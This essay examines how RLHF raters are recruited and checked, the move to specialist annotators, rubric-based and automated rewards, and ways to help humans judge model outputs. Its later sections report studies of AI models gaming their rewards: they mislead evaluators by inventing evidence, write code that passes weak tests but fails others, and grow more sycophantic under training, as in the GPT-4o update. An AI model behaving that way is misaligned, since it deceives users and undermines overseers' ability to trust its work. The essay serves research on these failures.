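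In a case study of an unnamed AI developer, Invisible Technologies reports "accuracy ratings of nearly 95%". Earlier contractors had missed the client's targets for quality and volume. In under two months, Invisible built a team of 487 people who completed more than 5,000 tasks a day. Each person averaged about ten tasks a day, or one every 47 minutes in an eight-hour shift, so the work probably involved writing or research as well as quick choices.

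The case study doesn't define accuracy. Some of the work was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, and a reviewer can often mark such answers right or wrong. The team also did RLHF work, which involves preferences that can't be checked against a correct answer. Accuracy there might mean agreement with other raters or with the client's researchers, or the share of tasks that passed review. Since InstructGPT's raters agreed only about 73% of the time, 95% is probably a pass rate. If so, it depends on the reviewers' standards and doesn't count errors caused by a misunderstanding they shared with the raters. Even if the figure is correct, about 250 tasks a day are faulty.

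The 51.7% "average win rate" in Invisible's case study of Cohere appears to be a score from an automated test. It doesn't match the average of the 15 human win rates Cohere published against five models, which range from 30.7% to 71.7% and average 53.9%. Invisible also gives Cohere's Command A 91.5% on IFEval, another automated test, while Cohere reports 90.9%.

Even a correct win rate would still be weak evidence of Invisible's quality control, because it measures how Command A compared with its rivals. Careful raters might have found that Command A usually lost, while raters who chose at random would have given it a win rate of about 50%.

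## Who should judge: AI companies, ordinary raters, experts or machines

Checking raters' work can make them more consistent, but it doesn't settle whose judgment a model should follow. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that raters can play. They can act as an extension of the designers, giving the answers the designers would have given with more time. They can provide evidence about something the designers don't know, such as whether a claim is true or what most people find offensive. Or they can act as an authority, with a right to a say because they represent the public, and their decision carries weight even if the designers disagree.

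Each role calls for different raters and a different way of handling disagreement.

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement | A question that suits the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | As error, which the designers can overrule | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | As a sign that somebody is wrong | Is this dose of medicine correct? |
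| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | As information to keep, for example as a percentage | Is it offensive to repeat a rude word from a pop song? |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As a dispute to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

OpenAI's researchers chose extension for InstructGPT in 2022. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they mostly turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That year, Anthropic's researchers wrote of "helpful" and "harmless" that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They didn't filter crowdworkers by agreement, and hoped that a varied crowd would make up for that. Coyne classes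 Anthropic's approach as evidence, though he notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with the crowdworkers, which made the workers' judgments less independent.

Authority is rarer. Coyne's example is "jury learning", a 2022 method in which the developer still chooses which groups of people should decide a question, and in what proportions.

### The role of Invisible's raters

Invisible's work for OpenAI comes closest to extension, in which raters are meant to reproduce the client's own judgment. OpenAI's researchers designed the experiments, and in 2023 Invisible's managers decided which raters to drop based on quality and speed. A client that wants its own judgment reproduced has good reason to drop raters who can't do so.

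Francis Pedraza, Invisible's founder, gave Mukherjee and Tong a different reason for hiring specialists. He said OpenAI's computer scientists were not necessarily experts in Swedish history or chemistry. On those subjects the client is buying evidence. Coyne accepts this combination because the designers may simply want the correct answer. But the client should check raters against reliable sources, not its own researchers' opinions, or it may drop a historian for correcting those researchers.

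Paid raters don't have the authority of a jury. Raters in more than 100 countries are a varied group, but they aren't drawn at random from the public, and unlike jurors, they can be removed for working slowly. This affects who is responsible for a bad model. A company that writes the instructions and removes raters who depart from them can't fairly claim that the public chose its model's values. Coyne suggests the term "responsibility laundering" for such claims.

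Coyne recommends separating the questions and giving each its own raters and instructions. Invisible advertises expert comparisons that teach "tone, accuracy, and domain standards" together. He thinks the client can dictate the tone, but judging accuracy requires people who know the subject. Separate pipelines would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much a pleasant tone should count against a factual error.

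### From generalists to specialists

AI companies have increasingly paid for evidence about facts. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told Mukherjee and Tong in September 2024 that a year earlier "we could get away with hiring undergraduates". By the time he spoke, licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants were teaching Cohere's models. Pedraza likewise described Invisible's workforce as people with PhDs or master's degrees and "knowledge work specialists".

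In June 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with the vendor Scale AI. A spokesperson said OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Meta, a competitor, had just bought 49% of Scale, so expertise may not have been the only reason, although OpenAI said the change had begun before the deal. That September, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 people who were training its chatbot, Grok, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). The company cut generalist tutors and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

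The market for specialists was large by 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes tens of thousands of experts working part-time for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through Mercor, a competitor of Invisible. In August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found that recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour by October. But Cohere was still advertising for generalists in July 2026, and Invisible's marketplace, Meridial, has advertised for them too.

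At $400 an hour, one lawyer costs as much as 20 of the generalists in Meridial's advert, but may still be the better buy. If an answer relies on a law that a court has since struck down, all 20 generalists may miss the error, and the reward model would then learn to score confident, outdated legal advice highly.

Expertise matters less for questions of value. A doctor can say whether a dose is dangerous, but has no special right to decide whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying with a healthy adult. Qualifications also don't cover everything worth knowing about harm. Coyne points out that people in a vulnerable position may foresee harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to recruit varied raters as well as highly educated ones.

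Training data may contain little about such questions. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's 2022 dataset by the main value in each. Information seeking accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, while justice and human or animal rights accounted for 3%. The study included both preferred and rejected answers, so these figures are a better guide to what the conversations were about than to what raters valued. Still, a reward model trained on few examples about justice can learn little about it.

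### What machines can judge

Some tasks don't need a human to judge each answer. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. When Cohere trained its code specialist, a program that passed a fifth of its tests earned 0.2, and an answer with no valid code earned −1. A persuasive explanation doesn't raise the score of a program that fails. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests are too easy, and models also wrote many of Cohere's tests.

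Cohere's experience with Command A varied by subject:

- **Mathematics.** Synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model, worked better than human-written data. Cohere gave a model carefully chosen sample problems, had it invent new ones, and used LLM judges to check the solutions. An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person.
- **Languages.** Cohere collected answers from several of its models and let a reward model pick the best. Human evaluators found that these could match or beat the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets. That may partly reflect weak reference answers.
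- **Code.** New synthetic examples helped small models, which were learning from larger ones, but barely improved the large models. To advance its strongest coding models, Cohere needed human annotation and synthetic variations on existing examples.

Cohere also asked people which working programs they preferred, since code can pass its tests and still be hard to read. Their feedback kept the model from adapting too closely to the preferences of any one LLM judge. Human-annotated data was more common in safety work and in answering from supplied documents, because correctness there is harder to verify automatically.

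A written rubric allows automatic grading of work that has no simple test. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam for lawyers. For a memo about an unfair dismissal, a lawyer might award three points for the correct filing deadline and two for the relevant statute, and deduct four for an invented case. An LLM judge can then apply the rubric to thousands of memos, and each memo's total becomes the reward. This applies the lawyer's judgment to far more answers than individual ratings would, but it also spreads the lawyer's omissions, because the model gets no points for strengths the rubric leaves out.

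Invisible now sells this kind of work. Its offer to AI developers starts with reinforcement learning environments, where "rewards are graded by expert-designed rubrics and verifiers". One of these practice settings could be an imitation online shop where the model has to refund a customer. A program called a verifier would then check that the right customer got the right amount and that no other record changed. Invisible also offers custom evaluations to find a model's weaknesses.

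Invisible's competitors are moving the same way. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that AI companies need rubrics more than raw text. He has a commercial interest in this claim because Mercor sells rubrics, but OpenAI's purchases give it some support. In Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, a contractor describes a project that has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers through another vendor, Handshake AI. Each freelancer invents a professional persona and creates tasks that reflect real work, partly to test what the model can do.

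It is much harder to find out how many human preferences the leading companies still buy. One of the few published figures is Cohere's roughly 350,000 high-quality reward-model samples, and models labelled some of those. Coyne still described RLHF as the dominant alignment method in 2026. Mercor's payments show that AI companies want a great deal of human work, but the payments cover rubrics, demonstrations and tests as well as comparisons. Demand for human work has clearly survived automation, but it is unclear whether demand for human preferences has grown or shrunk.

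### Rewarding answers that persuade

Any of these judges can reward the answer that looks best over the one that is best, and training then favours whatever makes answers look good.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this problem, though the models it used are now very old. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it themselves. The evaluators saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

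| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all, but people approved their work more often. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up worse than chance. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

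A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The reward model for the reading task was never given the passage, and the model in training was given so little of it that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer reliably. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to give answers that sounded correct. The reviewers reran the experiment with the general reward model, supplied the passages and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

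They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers defended the missing passage as realistic, and they have a point, since human raters often can't check everything either. A passage in this test was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The two results are reasonably consistent. A model can learn to mislead when nothing in its training distinguishes true answers from plausible ones, but RLHF doesn't make this inevitable. For a vendor, this is a reason to give raters enough time and the right documents.

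Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a more specific form of the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, according to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how training can magnify such a preference.

Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Fully optimising the reward with a KL penalty of strength β changes the odds of an agreeable answer as follows:

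new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that endorsed a user's mistake 20% of the time before training would then do so 65% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real training may stop well short of the optimum, but a bias too slight to notice in any one rater's work can become obvious in the model. If raters instead reward polite corrections more highly, training makes corrections more common.

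### When users are the judges

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The company partly blamed a reward signal that the update had added, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, not paid raters. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlighted, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

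A user who clicks thumbs-up has no instructions to follow and no reason to check the facts. The click is decent evidence that the user liked the answer at the time, but not that the answer was true or good for them. Paid raters can also favour flattering answers, but a client can tell them to penalise flattery and check whether they do.

Some testers inside OpenAI had also felt the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version in A/B tests, and the results were favourable. OpenAI launched the update, wrongly trusting those results over its testers' doubts.

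### Helping people judge

AI can also help people find errors they would otherwise miss. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than the model did alone.

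Debate is another form of assistance. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions from the same reading test that Wen and colleagues used. The human judges couldn't read the passage, but they could see verified quotations from it. They chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. Evidently, persuasion is less dangerous when an opponent can expose a false argument. In both studies, though, the researchers could establish the right answer independently, and it is harder to know whether assistance works when nobody can do that.

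Written principles reduce the number of individual judgments people have to make. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people choose a set of principles and a language model uses them to decide which answers are better. Coyne reports that in early studies, AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at a much lower cost. The principles reflect the designers' preferences, but how the model interprets a word such as "harmful" depends on the text it was trained on. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variation of the method, a representative group of the public chooses the principles. This gives ordinary people a say in the rules without asking them to rate thousands of answers, but the AI company still decides whom to consult and whether to adopt the principles they choose.
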